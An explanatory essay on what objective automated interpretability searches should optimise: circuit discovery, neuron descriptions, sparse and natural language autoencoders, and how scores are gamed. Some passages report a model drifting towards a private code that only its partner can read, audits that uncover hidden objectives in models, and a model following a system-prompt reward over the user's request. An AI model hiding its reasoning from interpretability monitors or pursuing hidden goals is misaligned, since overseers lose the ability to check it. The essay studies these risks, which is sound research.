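# What Objective Should an Automated Interpretability Search Optimize?

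## What an automated interpretability search does and what it is scored on

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers work from the network's activations, the numbers it computes along the way. Engineers design a language model's training procedure, but training determines how the activations combine to produce the next word, and nobody writes a description of that process. Automated interpretability gives some of the work of reconstructing the process to a program, which proposes explanations, scores each one and keeps the best.

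Automation is attractive because there are so many candidate explanations. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards but still a common test subject. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts 144 attention heads in it, which move information between positions in the text, and 12 MLP layers, which transform the information at each position. Roughly 32,000 edges carry the output of one component to the input of another. If any subset of the edges can be an explanation, there are about 2^32,000 possible explanations, and a search needs a score to rank them. Researchers have not agreed on one. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes methods that overlap in use but have incompatible metrics.

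### What the search looks for

Many searches look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections (edges) proposed as the mechanism for one behaviour. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced an early and much-copied method, ACDC, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts at the network's output and works backwards, testing each component's incoming edges one at a time. It replaces the activation on an edge with a value from a different prompt and measures how much further the output moves from the original. If the extra change is below a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. People still have to choose the behaviour, the prompts, the metric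 and the size of the components, and work out what each remaining component does.

Other searches look for a description in words of part of a model, such as a neuron, which is a single unit inside an MLP layer. Since many neurons respond to several unrelated things, researchers often describe features instead. These come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote a description of each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token (a word or part of one) in a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations (Chen, 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*).

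A description can also cover a whole activation, which is everything a network has computed at one layer for one position in the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. They report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. Their trained systems reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

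The remaining kind of search starts with an algorithm and looks for the places in the network that carry it out. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A person might complete it by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and writing down the other. If the network does the same, some internal value should record which name occurs twice. To test a candidate location, a researcher replaces its value with the one from a sentence where Mary is the repeated name. Under the proposed algorithm, the answer should then switch from Mary to John. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is how often such swaps change the output as predicted. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, ranks methods for this problem separately from methods for circuit finding.

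### Measuring one sentence

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the field's best-known case study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and traced it to a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Researchers still use the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons: the right answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and there is earlier work to compare with.

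A language model assigns every possible next token a raw score, its logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, here Mary minus John. Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John (e^3.56 ≈ 35). But the logit difference doesn't measure the probability of any other token, and the right name's average probability was only 49%. A damaged network could therefore keep the same logit difference while giving most of the probability to words like "the".

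KL divergence takes in the whole distribution. For each token it multiplies the original probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the original and the new probability, and it adds up the results:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(token) · log [p(token) / q(token)]

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. A change that makes the model more confident in the correct answer, Mary, raises both the logit difference and the KL divergence, so it looks like an improvement by the first measure and damage by the second.

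To find out what a component contributes, researchers ablate it, replacing its activation with something uninformative and letting the rest of the network run. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant. They used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over other prompts. They averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name played which role. Resampling uses the component's activation on another prompt. According to Conmy and colleagues, its defenders argue that zeros and averages push a network too far from activations it could really have.

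Activation patching is the same operation with a carefully paired prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, describes it as three runs on two prompts. For IOI, the partner prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", whose answer is John. The first run stores the activations on the partner prompt. The second records the output on the original sentence. The third repeats the second with one stored activation pasted in. If Mary's lead over John shrinks, the patched component carried information that distinguishes the two sentences. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for the technique.

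The choice of partner sentence can change the task being studied. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the partner replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, which differs from simply producing the indirect object. Circuits found with different sets of pairs may therefore be circuits for different tasks.

### A toy model with three heads

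The behaviour of a score is easiest to see in a network small enough to work out by hand. Imagine one with three attention heads and the IOI sentence as its only task. Heads A and B both promote "Mary" and are backups for each other, so either alone does the whole job and the two together do no more. Head C suppresses "Mary". If S is the set of heads left running, the logit difference is

L(S) = 4 (if A or B is in S) − 1 (if C is in S)

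There are only eight possible circuits. The last column of the table assumes that Mary and John are the only possible outputs, so a logit difference L gives Mary a probability of 1/(1 + e^−L).

| Heads left running | Logit difference | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (full model) | 3 | 0 |
| A, C | 3 | 0 |
| B, C | 3 | 0 |
| A, B | 4 | 0.02 |
| A | 4 | 0.02 |
| B | 4 | 0.02 |
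| C | −1 | 1.07 |
| none | 0 | 0.50 |

The toy copies two awkward features of GPT-2 small. First, when Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads, which normally produce the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which they named backup name mover heads, took over. Second, they found negative name mover heads, which lower the logit of the right name, and guessed that these help the model hedge. Unlike the toy's A and B, which are interchangeable, the real backups mostly contribute little until the regular heads are ablated.

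### Objective and validation

The objective is the score that a search optimizes. Validation checks whether the resulting explanation is right, with a measurement the search did not use. The same measurement can serve either purpose, depending on whether it influenced the choice of explanation. If a researcher adjusts the search because of a validation result, that measurement becomes part of the objective.

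Khadka separates the reward used in the search from the checks on the resulting circuit. *MechRL* trains a program to delete edges, with a reward for small circuits and a penalty when the circuit's output differs too much from the full model's. Because a circuit could earn that reward and still be an artefact of it, Khadka then checks whether the circuit contains the components that people had found for the behaviour, whether ablating it destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size fails.

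In *Pando* (2026), a coding agent searched over interpretability tools, spending about 25 hours trying 78 variants of an automated investigator. It could test them only on models built for one scenario, car purchases. On those models, the final version's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, beat the stronger of two baselines by 4.9 points. The lead was 3.0 points on other scenarios and 1.9 on models that gave unfaithful explanations of themselves. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a smaller lead outside the development set is what one would expect if part of the gain were specific to the score being optimized.

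Validation sometimes contradicts the objective. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 descriptions causally and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect. OpenAI had warned that a high-scoring description might capture only a correlation.

Researchers usually validate a circuit by comparing it with a reference circuit that people found earlier, but Conmy and colleagues caution that these references probably include superfluous edges and miss important ones. A newer problem is that a search agent built on a language model could match a well-known reference from memory, without investigating anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when asked, describes the published IOI circuit, including the name mover and S-inhibition heads.

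### Three ways of gaming a score

Gaming here means raising the score without improving the explanation, whether or not this is intended. It can happen in three ways, which need different remedies.

The best-scoring explanation may not be the mechanism. A search for the highest logit difference in the toy model will return A, B or the pair, all of which score 4. It will never include C, although C is at work on every prompt. Conmy and colleagues saw this in practice when their searches on the IOI task, using logit difference as the objective, did not recover the negative heads. Minimizing KL divergence instead brings C back in, but A and C together then score a perfect zero, so the search can leave out B. The problem is not limited to backups. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components, so a circuit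 can score well because it performs better on those altered inputs than other circuits do. More computing power and more prompts will not fix these problems, because the search is already finding the circuits that score best.

A candidate can also win by luck, because every score comes from a finite set of prompts and so contains some noise. A search that keeps the best of many candidates tends to keep one whose noise raised its score. If 100 circuits are equally good and each is measured independently with a standard error of 0.1, the winner will on average appear about 0.25 better than it is. Testing the winner on fresh prompts exposes the error. Running the search on a control network in which there is nothing to find can also expose it. Conmy and colleagues ran their methods on "reset" networks as well as trained ones, and some methods fit the reset networks too, which suggests a tendency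 to find circuits that do not exist. Statisticians also correct for the number of tries, but *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a study of autonomous strategy discovery outside interpretability, shows by derivation that a search running inside such a correction can learn to exploit it.

When a model scores text explanations, the search may come to produce text that suits the model, whether or not people can read it. The objective used by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues does not require descriptions to be readable, and in some early runs they degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The team then began training with ordinary summaries and has not seen the problem since, though they think enough optimisation would bring it back. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the extreme case, a code in which each word stands for a direction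 in activation space and which only the reconstructing model can read.

A readable description can also score well by being vague. "Words related to law" may predict the activations of one feature quite well and those of fifty others equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) measured how often features share a description and found a collision rate of 82.1% in labels written by human experts. The paper did not test automated labels, but it predicts they will do no better because the usual objective doesn't penalize shared descriptions.

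### Six answers

Researchers have proposed, or assumed in practice, six answers to the question of what a search should optimise.

- A search should prefer the explanation from which someone can best predict or rebuild the network's activations.
- It should prefer the components whose ablation changes the network's output most.
- It should look for a circuit that reproduces the model's output when everything else is ablated (faithfulness), contains every component the model uses for the behaviour (completeness) and contains no others (minimality).
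- It should reward an explanation for fitting its own target better than it fits a chosen comparison, such as a similar feature or a different behaviour.
- It should leave the grading to a judge, a language model that reads the explanation and assesses it.
- It should measure what people or programs can do with the explanation, as in the auditing games that *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes, where a tool earns credit for helping an investigator uncover a behaviour hidden in a model.

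## The case for matching activations

On one view, an explanation is good if someone who has only the explanation can predict or rebuild the activations it describes. The appeal is mostly practical. Nobody has a list of the correct explanations for a language model, but anyone who can run the model can record as many activations as they like and check explanations against them. A search can also score an explanation of any part of the network, including parts whose purpose nobody has guessed.

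### Predicting a neuron from its description

The simplest version is simulation scoring, which OpenAI used to test neuron descriptions written by GPT-4. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

The vast majority of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly, and OpenAI looked for ways to raise the scores. Scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples to a description and then revised it based on the neuron's real activations. They also rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, although GPT-4's were still worse than people's. OpenAI also raised scores by changing the neurons instead of the method of describing them. It did this by training language models with a different activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output.

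Correlation penalizes overly broad descriptions only lightly. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose "stop" occurs ten times in a text of 1,000 tokens, six of them after one of those words, and the feature is fully on for those six and off everywhere else. The description "the word stop" is wrong about four of the ten, yet its predictions have a correlation of 0.77 with the feature's actual activations.

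Even a perfect correlation between predicted and actual activations would not show what a neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences. Both accounts predict the same activations, so no score based on activations alone can distinguish them. This is why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the GPT-4 descriptions in two ways. It checked whether a neuron activates on all and only the texts about a concept, and whether the neuron carries that concept's influence on the output.

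### Rebuilding activations from features

A sparse autoencoder works on whole activations. It approximates an activation x as a sum of learned directions d, each multiplied by a strength z that is zero for most features:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant. In the standard version, training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the strengths, with λ setting the balance between them:

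loss = E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)]

The penalty keeps most features switched off. Researchers usually report the result as explained variance, which is the same quantity as FVE:

FVE = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. Nothing in the loss rewards readable features. The hope is that sparsity does the work indirectly: if the autoencoder may use only a few directions at a time, it should rebuild activations well only if its directions are the ones the network uses.

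Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested that hope on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and summed about 20 of them to make each activation. They then trained four kinds of SAE, setting each to the correct number of features and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds reached an explained variance of around 0.67 but recovered almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, for example, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per activation, recovered 99.9%.

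A second test used a more realistic mixture, in which the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four kinds of SAE now had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Rare features contribute very little to the average error, so it is unsurprising that SAEs miss some of them. Rarity can't explain the first result, though, and the second shows that one SAE can recover several times as many of the true features as another with about the same explained variance.

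A real language model has no known features to count, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. A "frozen decoder" keeps its directions at their random starting values. A "frozen encoder" keeps the inputs each feature responds to fixed, except that training can adjust a threshold. A "soft-frozen decoder" lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or above (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The table gives their results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Probing measures how well the single best feature picks out a concept such as sentiment. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing the others.

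| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen features were also nearly as easy to describe as the fully trained SAE's. When a language model read a feature's description and judged which of 100 passages would activate the feature, it was right 88% of the time for the soft-frozen features and 90% for the fully trained ones.

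Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures don't guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features. That seems right, but the soft-frozen SAE is a less random baseline than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so the SAE may still have learned quite a lot. Explained variance was also significantly higher for the trained SAE than for the baseline in all 30 statistical comparisons, whereas probing separated the two in 21 and editing in 20. Reconstruction is evidence that an SAE has learned something about the activations, but only weak evidence that the individual features are the network's own.

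### Rebuilding activations from text

An SAE can express an activation only in its fixed set of features, and somebody has to work out what each feature means. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, uses ordinary text instead of features. Both of its halves, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, are adapted copies of the model under study.

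The verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector (a list of numbers) and contains a placeholder token. A language model normally converts every token into a vector before the first layer, and here the activation, suitably rescaled, takes the place of the placeholder's vector. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor is a copy of the same model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the passages, and a learned linear map turns its own final activation into a guess at the original. If h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, z the text and R(z) the guess, training minimizes

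loss = E‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns this by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to bring R(z) closer to h. The verbalizer affects the error only through its choice of words, and gradients can't pass through that choice because it is discrete. It therefore learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward −‖h − R(z)‖². In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

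Training was unstable when the verbalizer and reconstructor both started as plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both some initial training. They cut texts off at random points and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer was trained to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from Claude's answer. Claude saw only the text, so its answers were guesses about the activation based on what a reader would notice.

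The warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8, but progress slows because FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. For Gemma-3-27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Throughout this stage, a KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from the way it wrote after the warm start. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the text stays readable because of the warm start and this penalty.

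### Evidence that the text is informative

The method's developers make a good case that it finds things other tools miss. Earlier systems for describing activations in words were trained on questions with known answers, so they are limited to subjects where researchers can get those answers. An autoencoder needs only activations, and nobody has to think of the right question first. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The autoencoder's descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it answered. That led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Autoencoders have also helped automated investigators uncover a hidden objective in a model.

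Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions conveyed five kinds of information that they expected the activations to contain. For three Claude models, the descriptions conveyed more of this information as FVE rose, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder improved from 83% to 86%. The researchers also checked whether the autoencoder's two halves were using a private code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly relied on the text's ordinary meaning.

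The most striking evidence comes from editing the descriptions. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. In that description, the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

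A second experiment is harder to dismiss than the first, which a sceptic could say only pushed the model towards the word "mouse". The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code rewarding even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Editing the description so that even numbers were "penalized" made odd answers much more common. The result was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface. They take the result as evidence that the text captures what the model believes about its situation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading, in which the added vector acts much like a sentence in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. On that reading, the activation influences the answer, but it could just as easily be a record of the instructions or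 a leaning towards one answer as a belief.

Better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked training on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem and when an author had written, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. This is probably because a description has limited room, and details that help rebuild the activation replace details that would help an investigator.

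### False claims

The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an autoencoder may name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme are more reliable. For Opus 4.6, the source text supported 64% of them, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places or works and 24% of claims about details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to expect training to reduce false claims in the descriptions. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so the reward should have favoured true claims. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

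In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that the share of claims the source text contradicted or didn't support grew along with FVE. In four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, such claims made up between 76% and 93% of the total. An unsupported claim can still describe the activation correctly, since a model can represent something that isn't in the text, as Opus 4.6 did with its imaginary Russian, but this can hardly explain most of them.

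Yet the descriptions also became more useful. Lek and colleagues gave a judge the description of one sentence, such as "Alice lent Bob a book", or of a near twin, such as "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked who had lent the book. After the warm start, the judge assigned the correct answer two to three times as much probability with the right description as with the twin's. A few hundred training steps later, the ratio was between three and eleven.

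A text can become more informative and less accurate at the same time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this is possible because reconstruction only requires the text to pick out the right activation, which it can do while misdescribing it. Suppose a description links an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The link to those words may be enough for the reconstructor. If the description instead added that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

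*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports two tests of one released autoencoder. In all 320 comparisons with descriptions from other conversations, the reconstructor matched an activation to its own description. When the alternative was the same description with one claim falsified, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is compatible with guessing. The second test treats the verbalizer's original description as true, but that description probably already contained false claims, so some comparisons may have been between two partly false descriptions.

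### Starting from false descriptions

In July 2026, researchers tested the connection between accuracy and reconstruction more directly by changing what Claude wrote for the warm start. They ran Anthropic's released code on Qwen2.5-7B, another small Alibaba model, with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. With Claude's usual summaries, the autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.70.

The researchers first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbalizer learned to repeat it faithfully, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 rounds, an eighth of the run. The researchers then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries, so that it would be harder to remove. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 200. By the end, 2 descriptions in 1,000 mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed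 affection for it. This is probably because each description was limited to 150 tokens, and praise of Carthage uses up tokens without helping to distinguish one activation from another.

This is encouraging for the method because it means training can discard a bias Claude introduces, at least if the bias is useless for reconstruction. The last experiment was less encouraging. The researchers told Claude to work out what the model was probably attending to and then write related nonsense in which every statement was false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Claude Opus 4.8 later split the finished autoencoders' descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and graded each claim's plausibility given the text.

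| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from falsehoods almost caught up with the normal one on reconstruction, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning made its descriptions very slightly more truthful and the normal autoencoder's much less truthful. An FVE of about 0.7 is therefore very weak evidence that the claims in a description are true.

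The size of the problem may differ with other models and training sets. Qwen2.5-7B is small and rather old, and it was ​studied with a small training set. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims with a lower FVE, 0.61. The grader also judged whether claims fitted the text, which is slightly different from whether they correctly described the model's internal computation. The difference hardly matters for a claim such as "the text is about a book" when the text is a guide to exercise.

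### Why false text can rebuild an activation

The researchers suggested two causes. One is that a description needs only a little accurate information for the reconstruction to work. Even when told to lie, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word has a large influence on the activation there. Descriptions usually end with a paragraph about that word. Earlier work had found that removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs barely affects it. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on Claude's final paragraphs alone, it reached 0.67.

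Bazzani and Mossing found similar evidence when they trained a reconstructor on Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no description. Its FVE was 0.64. Scores aren't strictly comparable between models, but it appears that a description could achieve a large part of a typical FVE just by quoting the last few words.

The other possible cause is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. If the verbalizer regularly writes about Portuguese fishing villages when the text is about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor can learn to translate one into the other. An experiment on the larger Qwen3.6-27B supports this. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its descriptions had no basis in the text, yet swapping them for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.22. Rewriting the general topic and style while keeping those details lowered it by only 0.07,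 so the reconstruction depended more on the false details. Both causes could well operate at once.

### Changing the reward

If reconstruction doesn't reward truth, the obvious remedy is to reward truth as well. The experimenter on Qwen3.6-27B added a fact-checking term to the reward, equal to the share of names, numbers and similar details in a description that also occur in the source text. Over 800 training steps, that share rose from 12% to 42%, and the FVE rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.419. So true details worked at least as well for reconstruction as false ones. But the check only looks for matching strings, so a verbalizer could satisfy it by copying names from the text and saying something false about them. The check also can't test claims about what the model is doing with the text.

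Bazzani and Mossing used a language model as the fact-checker, which can assess whole claims. When they penalized false claims throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer but became vague. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary autoencoder's description wrongly included UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised one's had "likely university setting". Applying the penalty only for the last 50 rounds made claims substantially more accurate with little extra vagueness, but the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts that they had planted in the activations.

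Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task. A reconstructor that must give a single best guess will aim for the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose that an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability, and a description narrows it to east or west. East and west average to zero, as do all four directions, so the best guess does not improve and the reward does not increase. In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation blurred with random noise, and it must use the description to help remove the noise. If the blurred copy could be either north or east, the description now shows that the activation points east, which increases the reward.

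On all three models, Flow-NLA kept nearly all the gain in usefulness and produced fewer false or unsupported claims than the standard method. The share of such claims fell from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B and from more than 80% to about 72% on the other two models. Lek and colleagues note that the new reward still favours whatever helps predict the activation, which can include unsupported wording.

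## The case for measuring the effect of ablation

Activations alone can't show whether the full-stop neuron signals a capital letter or counts sentences, but switching it off might. If it signals a capital letter, switching it off should make the next word less likely to begin with one. On the second view of what a search should optimize, any component belongs in the explanation if changing it changes the output, and it scores higher the more the output changes.

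Measuring the effect of ablation addresses a weakness of activation matching. A network can compute something that no later part of it uses. A description might predict that activation perfectly, even though ablating the activation would have no effect on the network's output.

### The indirect effect

Let m be a measure of the output, such as Mary's logit minus John's, x the original prompt and x′ its partner. Swapping the whole prompt changes the measure by m(x′) − m(x), the total effect. The indirect effect through a component c is the change from swapping only that component's activation:

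IE(c) = m(x, with c set to its value on x′) − m(x)

The term "indirect effect" comes from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses it in this sense. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the partner, so the total effect is −6. If patching one head lowers the difference to 1, the indirect effect through that head is −2, a third of the total. Zero and mean ablation use the same formula with a different replacement value.

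The name "indirect effect" is slightly misleading, because a component's indirect effect includes both its direct influence on the output and its influence through later components. Patching a single edge isolates one of these routes.

### Testing every edge

Exact activation patching requires one run of the network for each component on each prompt. This takes little compute for the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, but testing all of its edges on a thousand prompts would take about 32 million runs. A larger model has more edges, and each run requires more compute.

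ACDC runs its tests in a network that it has already partly ablated. If G is the full network and H the circuit so far, ACDC deletes an edge when

KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ

where τ is a threshold chosen by the researcher. Deleted edges keep their partner-prompt values in all later tests, so an edge's score depends on what ACDC has removed before it.

In the toy model, each head has one edge to the output. If ACDC tests A first, it deletes A, because B alone is enough to keep the KL divergence at zero. Deleting B would then raise the divergence to 1.07, so B stays. Deleting C would raise it by only 0.02, so C stays only if the threshold is below 0.02. If ACDC tests B first, it keeps A instead. Conmy and colleagues report both problems in real networks. The order of testing affected their results in one case, and on the IOI task ACDC recovered the negative heads only at very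 small thresholds, even with KL divergence.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all these runs with an estimate. A gradient gives the rate at which the output measure changes when some internal value changes slightly. EAP multiplies this rate by the size of the swap. For an edge from component u to component v,

effect ≈ (u's activation on x′ − u's activation on x) · (gradient of m with respect to v's input)

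Scoring every edge in the network takes three passes. A forward pass on the partner prompt gives the first set of activations, and a forward and a backward pass on the original prompt give the second set and all the gradients.

However, EAP assumes the output changes linearly with the activation. If the output is flat around the original activation, the edge scores zero, no matter how much a larger change to the activation would affect the output. This always happens when the metric is KL divergence from the original output. At the original prompt, that divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and every edge scores zero.

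Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, propose a remedy, EAP-IG, which borrows a technique called integrated gradients. It blends the two prompts' embeddings, the vectors that represent their tokens at the network's input, and averages the gradient over m blends:

effect ≈ (u's activation on x′ − u's activation on x) · (1/m) Σ (gradient at blend k/m, for k = 1, …, m)

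In principle this makes it m times slower than EAP, but five blends were enough in practice. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with those from exact patching, and EAP's correlation was always lower. EAP-IG was better at finding the few dozen most important edges, which matter most for a small circuit, but its estimates were not consistently closer to the size of the true effects.

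Gradients can also count an effect twice. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from attention, which multiplies two quantities computed from the same input. If the input is 3 and the quantities are 4 × 3 = 12 and 5 × 3 = 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero would lower the product by 180, but the gradient is 4 × 15 + 5 × 12 = 120, so multiplying the input by the gradient estimates a drop of 3 × 120 = 360. The paper's method, GIM, halves the gradient at such multiplications.

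RelP, a related method, makes the same correction and also treats the network's other non-linear steps as linear during the backward pass. It needs one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* needs ten. They used RelP to score individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found that about 200 neurons almost fully accounted for how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

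### When components back each other up

Better estimates of the wrong quantity don't help. The toy model has a logit difference of 3 with all its heads running and 0 with none. The table shows the effect of ablating one head from the full model, and of restoring one head to a model with no heads running.

| Head | Change when ablated from the full model | Change when restored to the empty model |
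|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +4 |
| B | 0 | +4 |
| C | +1 | −1 |

A search that ranks heads by the size of the first change puts C at the top, although C suppresses the right answer. A and B, the two heads that produce the right answer, tie for last with a score of zero. The measurements are all correct, but single ablations detect only heads that are necessary, and neither A nor B is necessary while the other is running.

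Restoring heads one at a time has the opposite weakness. Suppose two heads, D and E, raise the logit difference by 4 only when both are running. Ablating either one removes the whole 4, but restoring either one to an empty model adds nothing.

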